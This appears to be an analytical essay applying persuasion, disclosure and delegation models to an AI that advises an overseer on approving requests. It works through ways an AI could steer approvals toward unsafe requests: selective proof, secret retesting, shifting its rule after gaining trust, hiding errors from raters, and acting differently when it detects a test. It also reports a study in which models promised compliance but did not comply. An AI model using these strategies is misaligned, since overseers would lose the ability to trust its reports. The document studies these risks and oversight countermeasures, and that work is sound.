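Someone who read only the journals would have found positive results in 48 of 51 trials, or 94%. The FDA considered 38 of 74 trials positive, or 51%. The drugs' average advantage over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. The exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs, so a reader who scaled down every published result by the average amount would still have misjudged some drugs.

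Some of this was misreporting rather than silence. In the 11 articles that presented unsuccessful trials as positive, the researchers highlighted a favourable result as if it were the trial's main outcome. Nine of the articles left out the planned main outcome. Turner and colleagues also cannot tell how often companies withheld results and how often journals rejected them.

Their count of unpublished trials also leaves out articles that cover several trials at once. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, a later analysis of the same 74 trials, found that 32 had no article of their own, but 23 of these appeared in pooled articles. Only 5% of the pooled articles reached a negative conclusion, always about safety. The companies had technically made these trials public, but readers could rarely find the original result.

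The FDA sees each trial's plan before the trial starts, so it knows which results to expect. Journal readers didn't see these plans and couldn't tell an unpublished trial from one that nobody had run. From 2005, leading medical journals required researchers to register trials in advance, and a 2007 law extended public registration in the United States. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. Researchers had openly published 7 of the 15 unsuccessful trials (47%), compared with 4 of 37 (11%) for the older drugs on a slightly revised count. Journals exaggerated the average effect by 0.05, down from 0.10. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major role, but that much of the improvement might have happened without them.

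### Choosing what to investigate

Registration makes a missing result easy to notice, but the company still decides which trial to run. Kamenica and Gentzkow show how much this kind of choice can help a sender. In their model, the sender publicly chooses a test, sees the result in private, and can then prove the result, make a vaguer true statement about it or say nothing. They prove that this game has the same possible outcomes as the one in which the sender must report every result.

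The results unravel, meaning that the overseer can infer the ones the AI withholds. In the approval case, the AI announces its best test, which passes 3 in 7 of the unsafe requests. It then proves the 60 passes and stays silent about the 40 fails. Because the overseer knows that the AI ran the test, they take silence to mean a fail. The AI gets 60 approvals, as it would with full commitment.

An AI that already knows which requests are safe can use the same test. If a request is safe, the AI is content with the test because the request is certain to pass. If it is unsafe, the AI prefers a 3 in 7 chance of approval to none. Because the AI chooses the same test in both cases, its choice doesn't reveal whether the request is safe. Titova and Zhang discuss work by Koessler and Skreta on senders who learn the state before choosing a test.

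The overseer must know about every test the AI runs. Suppose the AI secretly repeats the test after a fail, and the second result is independent of the first. An unsafe request then gets at least one pass 67% of the time, so the AI can show a pass for 77 requests out of 100, and only 39% of those 77 are safe. An overseer who didn't expect this would approve all 77, although one who did would refuse them all.

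Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor is in a similar position. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Prosecutors would volunteer evidence against the accused anyway, so the court can expect to see both kinds. But the rule leaves them free to choose what to investigate. It limits them mainly when evidence turns up that they didn't look for, such as an unexpected witness.

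### Choosing which truth to prove

An AI that knows the state may not need a test. Titova and Zhang study a sender who wants the same thing in every state, can prove any true statement and can't commit to a reporting rule. The receiver has a finite list of actions. Titova and Zhang prove that the sender can bring about any pattern of decisions that meets these conditions:

- In every state, the sender does at least as well as it would by proving the exact state.
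- Each action is the receiver's best choice if all they know is that the state is one of those that lead to it.
- Each state always leads to the same action.

Every equilibrium meets the first two conditions, and also meets the third unless the receiver sometimes chooses at random. The sender can do as well as it could with full commitment if and only if at least one of the best patterns under commitment meets all three conditions.

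In the approval case, the best pattern under commitment fails the third condition because the overseer approves only 3 in 7 of the unsafe requests. If a provable message could get an unsafe request approved, the AI would send it for all 70 of them, and the overseer would stop approving. With only two states, the AI can therefore get at most 30 approvals.

But real requests differ in more ways than being safe or unsafe. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of request, three safe and seven unsafe. The AI can prove that a program makes no network connections, which is true of all three safe kinds and three of the unsafe ones. It gives this proof whenever it can and otherwise says nothing. Half of the requests that come with the proof are safe, so the overseer approves all of them, and the AI gets 60 approvals per 100 requests. The AI has no reason to prove anything more about a safe request,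 because the request is already approved. It can't give the proof for the other four unsafe kinds, because those programs do make network connections. The AI therefore reaches the commitment limit without running a test, making a promise or saying anything false.

How close the AI can get to this limit depends on how finely the facts divide the unsafe requests. If 20 of the 70 unsafe requests had one kind of fault and 50 had another, the AI could group the 20 with the 30 safe ones and get 50 approvals. Titova and Zhang prove that, with two possible actions, the gap between what the AI can achieve and the limit shrinks to zero as each kind becomes rarer, and that there is no gap if the state varies continuously.

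The facts that divide the requests can be unrelated to safety. Titova and Zhang also let the sender make provable statements about a label that affects neither side's payoff. Suppose each request has a random serial number that only the AI can see. The AI could prove that a request is "either safe or numbered below some limit", with the limit set so that 3 in 7 unsafe requests fall below it. This would again win 60 approvals, even if all unsafe requests were otherwise alike.

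An AI can also use this method when the overseer has more than two options. Titova and Zhang take an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, restated here as a decision about access. A plan's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 48. The overseer grants limited access if the expected quality is at least 16 and full access if it is at least 32. Limited access is worth 1 to the AI and full access is worth 3. If the AI proved every plan's exact quality, it would get 1.33 on average.

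The AI does better by grouping plans. Whenever a plan's quality is either between 8 and 11 or above 21, the AI proves only that it falls in one of those two ranges. The average quality in this group is exactly 32, so the overseer grants full access. Plans between 11 and 21 average 16 and get limited access, and those below 8 get none. The AI's average payoff rises to 2.08, which is also the most it could get with commitment. With more than two options, however, the best grouping under commitment may give the AI less for some plans than it would get by proving their quality. Without commitment, the AI would prove the quality of those plans instead of keeping to the grouping.

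Unravelling remains possible in all of these examples. If the overseer takes anything short of proof of safety as a sign of danger, the AI with ten kinds of request proves that the safe ones are safe and gets 30 approvals. In other equilibria, the AI's statement also covers one or two of the unsafe kinds, and the AI gets 40 or 50 approvals. The AI obeys the ban on false statements in all of these equilibria, so the ban doesn't by itself determine how far the AI can steer the overseer. The number of approvals depends on how much proof the overseer expects.

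## Which of these conditions fits an AI?

In the approval case, an AI that can commit to its best test gets 60 approvals per 100 requests. With cheap talk it gets none, and if it must prove that each request is safe, it gets 30. The figure that applies to a real AI adviser depends on whether it follows a stable reporting rule and whether the overseer knows that rule. Current systems follow fairly stable rules, but their overseers don't know those rules well. An AI is therefore closest to a sender with commitment when requests are frequent and routine and their results soon become visible, and closest to cheap talk when requests are rare and nobody sees the results.

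### A fixed rule that the overseer has to learn

A developer trains a language model, fixes its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) and uses the same weights across a vast number of conversations, so Collina and colleagues treat releasing a model as a form of commitment. Hasani Balyani and colleagues use cheap talk instead, because a language model produces its message after receiving the facts and can't bind itself to a policy that outsiders have verified.

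An AI can be committed to a rule for turning facts into words even though it speaks after seeing the facts, just as a medical test gives its result after the sample arrives. Commitment requires only that the rule stay the same whatever the facts turn out to be, and fixed weights provide that. But the rule may be useless. An AI whose weights make it call every request safe has in effect committed to babbling, and an overseer who knows this will refuse everything.

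The lack of a verified policy is a more serious problem, although the overseer may learn the policy from experience. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, study a sender who announces no policy and a receiver who looks at how past decisions turned out after each message. If the receiver learns well, a sender who uses the same policy every time still gets close to its payoff under commitment, even without knowing how the receiver learns.

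The closer the AI gets to its limit, the longer this learning takes. If the AI passes 42% of unsafe requests, 50.5% of the passes are safe, and the overseer needs the results of about 40,000 passes to be reasonably sure that most are safe. If the AI passes only 35% of unsafe requests, 55% of the passes are safe, and about 400 results are enough. With this stricter test, the AI gets about five fewer approvals per 100 requests.

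An AI could also change its rule once the overseer trusts it. Suppose it passes only the safe requests among the first 200 and then passes all of the next 150. An overseer who approves as long as at least half of all past passes were safe will approve 60 requests in the first period and 150 in the second. That total is 60% of the 350 requests, so the AI doesn't beat the limit. But all 105 unsafe approvals come in the second period, when the stakes may be higher. Lin and Chen construct a different decision problem in which a sender gets well above the limit against a receiver who goes by past averages. They also show that a sender stays close to the limit against a more careful learner, one who could not have gained much by replacing every use of one action with another.

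All of this requires the overseer to learn how things turned out. People soon notice that a program has crashed, but they may never discover that an investment plan was worse than one the AI didn't mention.

### Does training on ratings choose the rule?

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and the training makes the kind of response they prefer more likely. Shin (2026) argues in *The Compliance Gap* that this process turns an AI's words into a persuasive signal of the kind Kamenica and Gentzkow describe. On this view, the AI doesn't need to plan anything, because the comparisons favour ways of reporting that lead people to believe it did what they asked.

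Shin told six models, released in 2024 and 2025, to read 50 files one at a time. In the 60 sessions that didn't further emphasize this instruction, no model followed it, although the models agreed to in at least 90% of cases. Nine people then judged from the text alone whether the model had complied in each of a set of sessions. Their majority verdict was wrong for all 15 sessions in which it had.

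These results fit babbling better than successful persuasion, although Shin concludes the opposite. In Bayesian persuasion, the receiver knows the sender's rule, and the messages carry some information. Here the models nearly always promised to comply and never did, so anyone who knew this would learn nothing from the promise, which can only influence someone who takes it at face value.

The experiments support the narrower claim that ratings shape what an AI reports and does. The models complied 97% of the time when told to write down a reason for each decision, which a rater can see, but only 4% of the time when told to mask personal data before analysing it.

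*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when raters see only part of what an AI did. In its main example, an AI installs software and the rater sees only a log, from which the AI can hide error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that the installation works half the time, and the rater gives 1 point if it works, 0 if the AI skips it and −2 if it fails. An AI that tries the installation without hiding errors earns −0.5 points on average, so it does better by skipping it.

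If the AI tries and hides any errors, a failure leaves an empty log, just as skipping does. A rater who thinks there is only a 10% chance that an empty log means a hidden failure will rate it −0.2. Trying and hiding errors then gets an average rating of (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4, higher than either alternative, although its true value is still −0.5.

Lang and colleagues prove that when such ratings lead to a worse policy than the best one, the policy must have at least one of two faults. It may make raters overestimate its results more than the best policy would, as in this example. Or it may serve the user less well in order to stop raters from underestimating its results, for instance by filling the log with detail that the user doesn't want. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. Lang and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Denison and others and by Wen and others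 as evidence that models do become deceptive when raters have a limited view or limited time.

The problem disappears if the rater knows the AI's policy and reasons perfectly. They would know that this AI never skips the installation, and would give every empty log −2. The average rating would then be the correct −0.5. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic, and in the rest of their analysis the rater's beliefs about what each log means don't change with the AI's policy.

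A sender with commitment takes into account that overseers will trust a more lenient test less, but training against raters with fixed beliefs does not account for this. If raters approve every request that the AI reports as a pass, the AI gets more approvals by passing more unsafe requests. Training would then push the share of unsafe requests that pass beyond 3 in 7 and towards 100%, which is the same incentive as in cheap talk. Once overseers noticed, they would stop approving. Training on ratings would select the AI's best test only if raters' trust fell as the test became more lenient, and fell soon enough to affect the training. Retraining models on how people responded over months of use might create that kind of pressure, but neither Shin nor Lang and colleagues test this.

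### Can tests reveal the rule?

Before an AI is deployed, evaluators can give it thousands of cases with known answers and count how often it passes unsafe requests. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (Zhang and Li, 2026) works out when such a count is enough. In the paper's model, the AI's report follows a fixed policy with some probability, and otherwise the AI chooses the report freely. The overseer never finds out which happened. Before the AI goes into use, a trusted certifier publishes a sample of its reports alongside the true state in each case.

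Zhang and Li show that the overseer needs to know only how often each recommendation occurs with each state, and doesn't have to separate the fixed policy from the free choices. If the sample shows that following the recommendations benefits the overseer, there is an equilibrium in which the overseer follows them. The result assumes that the AI can't influence the sample and that it behaves the same way in use as it did when the certifier collected the sample.

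The second assumption is doubtful for current models, which can often recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it studied represent test prompts and ordinary prompts differently inside the network. This alone doesn't show that they behave differently, and the evidence on behaviour is mixed:

- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.
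- On the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes adding one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's rate hardly moved, from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single task.
- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and others that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

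Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 is often aware of being in a test and doesn't always mention it. In 43% of audit transcripts for the later Mythos 5.2, the company found signs that this awareness had shaped one of the model's choices. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic says little about how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse.

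*EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains why a model could behave either better or worse in tests than in use. It may behave well because it is in a test, or badly because it can tell that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. In the approval case, suppose the AI passes 30 of the 70 unsafe requests in tests but 50 in use. An overseer who relies on the tests approves 80 of every 100 requests, and only 37.5% of those are safe. The approval rate exceeds the 60% limit because the overseer is wrong about the AI's rule for passing requests. If the AI instead passes 40 unsafe requests in tests and 20 in use, the overseer refuses everything, even though 60% of the requests the AI passes in use are safe.

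### When the AI keeps to its rule some of the time

A model that usually follows a known rule resembles the sender that Lipnowski and colleagues study, who can rewrite a report with some probability. The AI in the approval case keeps its 60 approvals if it can rewrite at most 3 in 7 of its results, and gets none if it can rewrite more. This figure assumes that it is equally likely to depart from its rule on safe and unsafe requests. If it departed only on unsafe ones, the overseer would stop trusting it if there were more than 30 departures per 100 requests.

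Lower reliability can also help the receiver. In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a country's leader wants a firm to invest and commissions a report from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment, worth 2 to the leader, if it believes the economy is at least 75% likely to be good. It makes a small one, worth 1, if it puts that probability between 25% and 75%, and otherwise invests nothing. The bank has a known probability of being independent, and if it isn't, the leader decides what the report says.

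| Probability that the bank is independent | Average investment | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 3/4 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Below 2/3 | 1 | 0.25 |

If the bank is fully independent, the leader commissions a report that never makes the firm certain of the state of the economy. The firm always makes at least a small investment, but does no better than it would without a report. If the bank has a 2/3 chance of being independent, the firm knows that good news may come from the leader. To keep good news believable, the leader has to commission a report that reveals the state of the economy whenever the bank is independent, which lets the firm avoid some bad investments. Below 2/3, even with such a report, the firm would make only a small investment after good news and none after bad news. The leader therefore does best to reveal nothing, because the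 firm then makes a small investment every time.

An overseer who chooses between no access, limited access and full access could benefit from an AI's imperfect reliability in the same way. This can't happen in the approval case, because after a fail the overseer already knows that the request is unsafe, so the AI has no further bad news to reveal.

Lipnowski and colleagues find that sudden collapses of this kind are common at intermediate levels of reliability but rare when reliability is almost perfect. An AI that departs from its rule once in a thousand reports can therefore usually steer its overseers about as well as one that never does.

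### Checking how often each message appears

An overseer who can't observe the AI's reporting rule may still be able to count its messages. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, give the example of universities that publish their grade distributions. Outsiders can't check whether each student deserved their grade, but they would notice if everyone got an A. Lin and Liu call a reporting rule credible if the sender can't gain from any change to it that keeps the frequency of each message the same.

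In the approval case, the AI promises to use its best test, so the overseer expects 60 passes and 40 fails per 100 requests. If the AI passed everything, the overseer would notice the extra passes. But the AI could pass 60 unsafe requests and fail the other 10 unsafe ones and all 30 safe ones. The overseer would see the expected 60 passes and approve 60 unsafe requests.

An AI that only wants approvals has no reason to do this, because it gets 60 approvals either way. Lin and Liu prove that when the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, counting messages is enough to make any reporting policy credible, as long as the receiver wants to act on the messages. So this AI can get its 60 approvals without any form of commitment beyond the message count.

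But the AI has no reason to keep its promise either, and a slight preference could decide whether it does. Lin and Liu show this with two examples that use the same probabilities as the approval case. A car dealer earns 2 from any sale, but an unsold car is worth 1 to the dealer if it is good and nothing if it is bad. The dealer would gain by failing good cars and passing the same number of bad ones. Buyers expect this, so the dealer can't tell them anything useful. A school, by contrast, gains 2 when an employer hires a strong student and 1 when an employer hires a weak one. It would lose by swapping their grades, so employers can believe the grades.

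An AI would be like the dealer if a safe request still had some value after being refused, for example because the AI could submit it again later with proof. It would be like the school if it cared even slightly about the overseer's payoff. That concern wouldn't change the AI's test under full commitment, but without full commitment it gives the AI a reason to keep its promise. This secures the 60 approvals, though the overseer still gains nothing from the advice.

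Counting messages helps the overseer much more when the AI advises on computing budgets and wants each job to get 0.12 more than it needs. With cheap talk, this AI can tell the overseer only whether a job's needs are low or high. Suppose the overseer knows that jobs' needs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and insists that the AI's reports be spread evenly too. The AI can then no longer inflate every report. It could only swap reports between jobs, but that would give large budgets to small jobs and small budgets to large ones, which it doesn't want, so it does best to report each job's needs exactly.

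To interpret the count, the overseer must know how common each state is. If the share of safe requests fell from 30% to 20% without the overseer noticing, the AI could still report 60 passes per 100 requests, but at most a third of the passed requests would be safe.

### Could developers reward the AI for revealing everything?

Economists usually take the sender's preferences as given, but developers have considerable influence over an AI's preferences. They could list the possible states, require the AI to say which one is true, and penalise it heavily for refusing to answer. If they did, it might seem pointless to ask which facts a strategic AI would choose to reveal.

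One difficulty is that developers usually can't list the states. For a question about a company's share price, the list might need only a few relevant facts, such as last quarter's sales. But nobody can list every way a large software change might fail, and if an AI only had to answer questions about the listed states, it could stay silent about everything else.

Making the answers true is harder still. Bayesian persuasion assumes that the sender reports its results truthfully, and a penalty for silence doesn't ensure that. The approval case has only two states, and an AI that had to name one would say "safe" every time. To penalise false answers, the developers must sometimes find out the truth. If they check 5% of approved requests, the penalty for each false "safe" they catch has to outweigh the value of 20 approvals to the AI.

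Developers could instead tie the reward to the overseer's beliefs. If the reward were the square of the probability the overseer assigns to safety, an AI with commitment would reveal everything. Without commitment, it would again claim that every request was safe. Rewarding the AI for making the overseer certain either way would remove its reason to favour "safe", but the AI would get the same reward for making the overseer certain of something false.

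Developers may also be unable to learn from ratings what to reward, even if they know exactly what the raters can see. In the installation example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the AI had arranged to hide errors, so developers can't tell from the ratings how much people object to the hiding. Lang and colleagues simulated a training method that takes the raters' limited view into account. It found the best policy in three of four cases, and they attribute one of those three successes to luck.

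## What can the overseer do to limit steering?

When the AI in the approval case commits to the test that serves it best, a pass leaves the overseer indifferent between approving and refusing. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that a judge in this position would gain from even a little more evidence. Any new finding about safety would give the overseer a reason to prefer one option.

### An independent check

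Suppose the overseer has their own check, which is right 80% of the time for both safe and unsafe requests. The AI passes 60 of every 100 requests, and 30 of those are safe. The check clears 24 of the safe ones and 6 of the unsafe ones. Approvals fall from 60 to 30, and the overseer makes 88 correct decisions instead of 70.

An AI that expects the check will choose a different test. If the check clears a request, the overseer approves it if the AI's report alone put the probability of safety at 0.2 or more. If the check rejects the request, the overseer approves it only if that probability was at least 0.8. Kamenica and Gentzkow's graph still shows the AI's best test, once the payoff at each probability accounts for the check's possible results. That test now gives one request in six a 0.8 probability of being safe and the rest a probability of 0.2.

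Suppose 18 of 60 requests are safe. The AI puts 8 safe requests and 2 unsafe ones into a group that the overseer approves whatever the check shows. Among the other 50, the check clears 8 of the 10 safe requests and 8 of the 40 unsafe ones. The overseer approves 26 of the 60 requests, or 43%, and is right 80% of the time, no better than with the check alone.

The same method gives the results for other levels of accuracy:

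| Accuracy of the overseer's check | Approvals per 100 requests | Correct decisions per 100 | Correct decisions with the check but no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| 60% | 50 | 80 | 70 |
| 70% | 42.9 | 87.1 | 70 |
| 80% | 43.3 | 80 | 80 |
| 90% | 38.5 | 90 | 90 |

A check that is right 60% or 70% of the time is worthless by itself, because a request that it clears is still no more than 50% likely to be safe. It helps the overseer because the AI responds by making its own test strict enough that the overseer will approve any request that passes it, even one the check rejects. With a check that is right 80% of the time, a test that strict would win the AI only 37.5 approvals, so it gets more by letting the check decide most requests. The overseer therefore makes fewer correct decisions with the 80% check than with the 70% one.

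*Testing, Disclosure and Approval* (Bizzotto, Vigier and Rudiger, 2020) finds a similar effect for certifiers, who combine what applicants disclose with tests of their own. A certifier may prefer to commit to a test that is less accurate or more expensive. If it can't commit to how much it will test, applicants may disclose less.

All these figures rest on the assumption that the check's errors are unrelated to the AI's. An AI that knew which unsafe requests the check would clear could pass exactly those.

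### Investigating at a cost

The overseer may be able to investigate as thoroughly as they like, but investigating takes resources. *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková and Montes, 2021) studies a receiver who hears from the sender and can then gather more information. The more uncertainty the investigation removes, the more resources it takes.

Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the overseer, and settling a 50–50 question with certainty costs 0.63. Under the cost formula that Matysková and Montes mainly use, the overseer then investigates whenever the probability that a request is safe is between 0.25 and 0.75. The AI's best strategy is to prevent this by making the requests it passes 75% likely to be safe. It gets 40 approvals per 100 requests, and the overseer makes 90 correct decisions. If that cost is halved, the overseer investigates between 0.1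 and 0.9, so the requests the AI passes must be 90% likely to be safe. The AI then gets only 33 approvals, and the overseer makes 97 correct decisions.

The overseer never investigates in this example. Matysková and Montes prove that this holds generally, because the sender can always supply whatever the receiver would have found out. They also prove that, with two states and two actions, making investigation easier never leaves the receiver worse off when the sender gains from persuasion.

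When the overseer has more than two actions, being able to investigate can leave them worse off. Suppose a budget should either rise or fall, with equal probability. If the overseer knew the right direction, they would move the budget two steps, but the AI would prefer one. If the overseer can't investigate, the AI leaves them 87.5% sure of the direction, just uncertain enough to move only one step. If they can investigate with fairly high effort, being 87.5% sure would tempt them to find out more and then move two steps. The AI therefore reveals less. At a level of effort that Matysková and Montes use as an illustration, it leaves the overseer only about 84% sure, and their average loss rises from 2 to about 2.25. Once investigating takes little enough effort, the AI can no longer prevent it and reveals everything.

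### Catching lies

An overseer could also check the AI's statements. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025), the sender commits to a rule for calling the state good or bad. A detector flags each false statement with a known probability and never flags a true one.

In the approval case, Min and Ederer's formula implies that the detector changes neither side's payoff unless it catches more than 4 in 7 lies. If it catches half, the AI compensates by lying more often, calling 60 of the 70 unsafe requests safe. The detector flags 30 of these, and the other 30 get through along with the 30 safe requests, so the AI still gets 60 approvals.

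A better detector reduces approvals, but it also leads the AI to lie about safe requests. If the detector catches 80% of lies, the AI calls more than half of the safe requests unsafe. When the detector flags one of these lies, the overseer knows the request is safe and approves it. When the detector misses one, the overseer can't distinguish the request from those the AI truthfully called unsafe. These two groups are the same size, so the overseer is willing to approve both. Per 100 requests, the AI gets 47 approvals and the overseer makes 83 correct decisions.

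Better detection can even hurt the overseer if the AI doesn't always keep to its rule. Suppose it keeps to the rule only a third of the time. If the detector catches 35% of lies, the overseer can't believe an unflagged "safe". The AI then does best to call every safe request unsafe, because a flagged lie shows the overseer that the request is safe. This reveals 35% of the safe requests, so the overseer makes about 80 correct decisions. If the detector catches 36%, an unflagged "safe" becomes just credible enough to believe. The AI goes back to using it for unsafe requests too, and the overseer makes only 70 correct decisions.

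People may not exploit a detector in this way. In an experiment on persuasion with fact-checking, Samad found that senders lied no more often when a device could flag their false messages. *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection* models a detector that can miss lies and flag true messages. In that model, greater accuracy increases lying when the detector catches few lies but reduces it when the detector catches many.

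Inspections can also work when the sender cannot commit. *Cheap Talk and Lie Detection* (2022) studies a sender who wants high actions and a receiver who can pay to inspect a claim. In the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, senders with the best news make precise, true claims. Those with the worst news imitate them, so the receiver inspects these claims at random. Senders in the middle make a vague claim that the receiver never inspects. An overseer with little time could therefore concentrate on inspecting the most favourable reports.

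### Fixing the decision rule in advance

Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a receiver who can also make commitments could learn everything the sender knows. In the approval case, the overseer commits to refusing every request unless the AI's evidence leaves no doubt that it is safe. If the AI chose a test that sometimes passed unsafe requests, it would win no approvals, so it picks one that passes only safe requests. It gets 30 approvals per 100 requests, and the overseer makes no mistakes.

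This threat is hard to carry out. Suppose the AI ignores the announcement and runs a test that passes all 30 safe requests and 2 of the 70 unsafe ones. Each request that passes is about 94% likely to be safe. The overseer would make 98 correct decisions by approving the requests that pass, but only 70 by sticking to the announced rule and rejecting them. If the AI expects the overseer to give in at 94%, it can expect the same at 80% or 51%, so it goes back to its original test. The threat to investigate in Matysková and Montes's model doesn't have this weakness, because the overseer would want to carry it out.

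A rule that demands certainty also fails when certainty isn't available. Suppose the best available test passes all the safe requests and 7 of the unsafe ones, so a request that passes is 81% likely to be safe. Under this rule the overseer would refuse everything, although approving the requests that pass would give 93 correct decisions. Requiring a probability of 80% would work much better, because the AI would have to use this test or one almost as good. But to choose that threshold, the overseer has to know roughly how good the available evidence can be.

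Overseers can commit to a rule by building it into software that grants permission only after certain tests and doesn't let them make exceptions. The software would also refuse good requests that nobody foresaw when writing the rule.

### Handing over the decision

When a decision has many possible answers, an overseer who commits to a response for each message is in effect letting the AI choose from a set of permitted actions. Economists call this delegation. The study of delegation began in 1977 with Bengt Holmström, who looked at an agent free to choose within fixed limits.

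In the example of the AI that advises on computing budgets, the AI wants each job to get a fixed amount more than it needs, which is its bias. Jobs' needs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the overseer's loss is the square of the difference between the budget and the need. With full delegation, the AI sets every budget too high by its bias, so the overseer's loss is the square of the bias. If the overseer caps the budget, the best cap is 1 minus the bias.

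| Bias | Loss when the overseer asks for advice | Loss with full delegation | Loss with delegation up to the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.0263 | 0.0064 | 0.0057 |
| 0.12 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 | 0.0121 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |

With a bias of 0.12, the best cap is 0.88, which limits the AI when a job needs more than 0.76. Those jobs need 0.88 on average, so the overseer would choose the same budget for them as a group. Below the cap, the AI uses everything it knows, whereas an AI that only gives advice can at most tell the overseer whether a job's needs are low or high.

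Delegation makes the overseer better off even though it increases steering. The average budget stays at 0.5 under cheap talk but rises to 0.62 with full delegation and 0.59 with the cap. The overseer accepts budgets that are too high on average in return for budgets that follow each job's needs.

In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) finds that delegating is better than asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. In the budget example, if the AI's bias is above about 0.29, the overseer does better to ignore the AI and always grant 0.5. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. A likely reason is that an agent who fears a veto proposes what the decision-maker will accept, so its proposals follow the facts less closely.

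The case for delegation has exceptions. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* shows that advice can beat delegation for some levels of conflict if it passes through an intermediary with the opposite bias. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) finds that, for decisions to accept or reject a project, advice and delegation are equally good when the agent's bias is small. When the decision-maker also has private information, advice is better. An overseer with a useful check of their own therefore has a reason to make such decisions themselves.

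In the approval case, full delegation would fail because the AI would approve all 70 unsafe requests. A quota of 30 approvals per 100 requests would limit the damage, but how much would depend on which requests the AI prefers to approve, and the overseer may not know that. All 100 decisions would be correct if the AI slightly preferred safe requests, but only 40 would be correct if it slightly preferred unsafe ones.

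*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies delegation to an AI whose aims are unknown. The overseer first runs tests that the AI can't tell apart from real use, and erases the AI's memory between them. Each time it acts, a misaligned AI must then weigh the risk that behaving badly will expose it in a test against the risk that behaving well will waste its chance to misbehave in real use.

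Suppose a deployed misaligned AI gains 4 from behaving badly and loses 1 from behaving well, while the overseer loses 1 from bad behaviour and gains 1 from good. The AI would still benefit from deployment as long as it had to behave well less than 80% of the time. With enough tests and a deployment rule fixed in advance, the overseer can push its rate of good behaviour close to 80%. Deploying even a misaligned AI would then be worth nearly 0.6 on average to the overseer, compared with 0 for not deploying it.

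An overseer who can't commit to a deployment rule can still use such tests to screen out misaligned AIs, but can't obtain the full 0.6. If the AI also remembers earlier tests, the tests are worthless to that overseer. The assumption that the AI can't recognise a test is doubtful for current models. But Chen and colleagues show that an overseer with commitment can still screen out almost all misaligned AIs when each AI gets imperfect clues about whether it is being tested.

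### Limiting what the AI is told

An AI can also do less harm if it knows less. Fudenberg and Liang study a designer who decides which patient attributes to show an AI before asking it who needs treatment. The AI is either aligned and reports the truth, or hostile and tries to make the outcome as bad as possible. To avoid detection, the hostile AI must tell lies that agree with statistics the designer already knows, such as the overall share of patients who need treatment and the size of each group.

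In the main example, 40% of patients need treatment, and the designer gains 1 from each correct treatment and loses 1 from each wrong one. Without the AI, the designer treats nobody and gets 0. The designer shows the AI an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, but the designer doesn't know how the attribute relates to need.

In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and an aligned AI reveals this. The designer treats them and gets 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the facts are the same, but a hostile AI falsely says that all the patients who need treatment are in the larger group. This claim fits the known total, so the designer treats the larger group and gets −0.6. An AI that merely wanted as many treatments as possible would tell the same lie.

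The designer can reduce this risk by showing the AI an attribute that picks out a smaller group. If that group contains just under 20% of patients, the AI can no longer get the larger group treated, because it would have to report that at least half of that group needs treatment, which is more than 40% of all patients. It can affect only the smaller group's treatment, so the designer gains or loses at most 0.2. Fudenberg and Liang call this the hedge point and the two extremes trust and distrust.

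| What the AI is shown | Worst payoff | Best payoff | When it is the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust: nothing | 0 | 0 | Probability of a hostile AI above 1/2 |
| Hedge: an attribute that picks out just under 20% of patients | −0.2 | 0.2 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Trust: an attribute that picks out 40% of patients | −0.6 | 0.4 | Below 1/3 |

The last column assumes that an aligned AI produces the best payoff and a hostile one the worst.

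If fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the AI can never get the larger group treated, even with the trust attribute. Each extra patient the AI can influence then raises the possible harm and the possible benefit by the same amount. This applies to the approval case, where only 30% of requests are safe. If the overseer shows the AI a feature that picks out 10% of requests, the AI can win approval for at most 10 of every 100 requests, whatever it reports. The overseer makes 80 correct decisions per 100 if those 10 are all safe, and 60 if they are all unsafe. The overseer can therefore guarantee at most 10 wrongful approvals per 100 requests without knowing the AI's aims.

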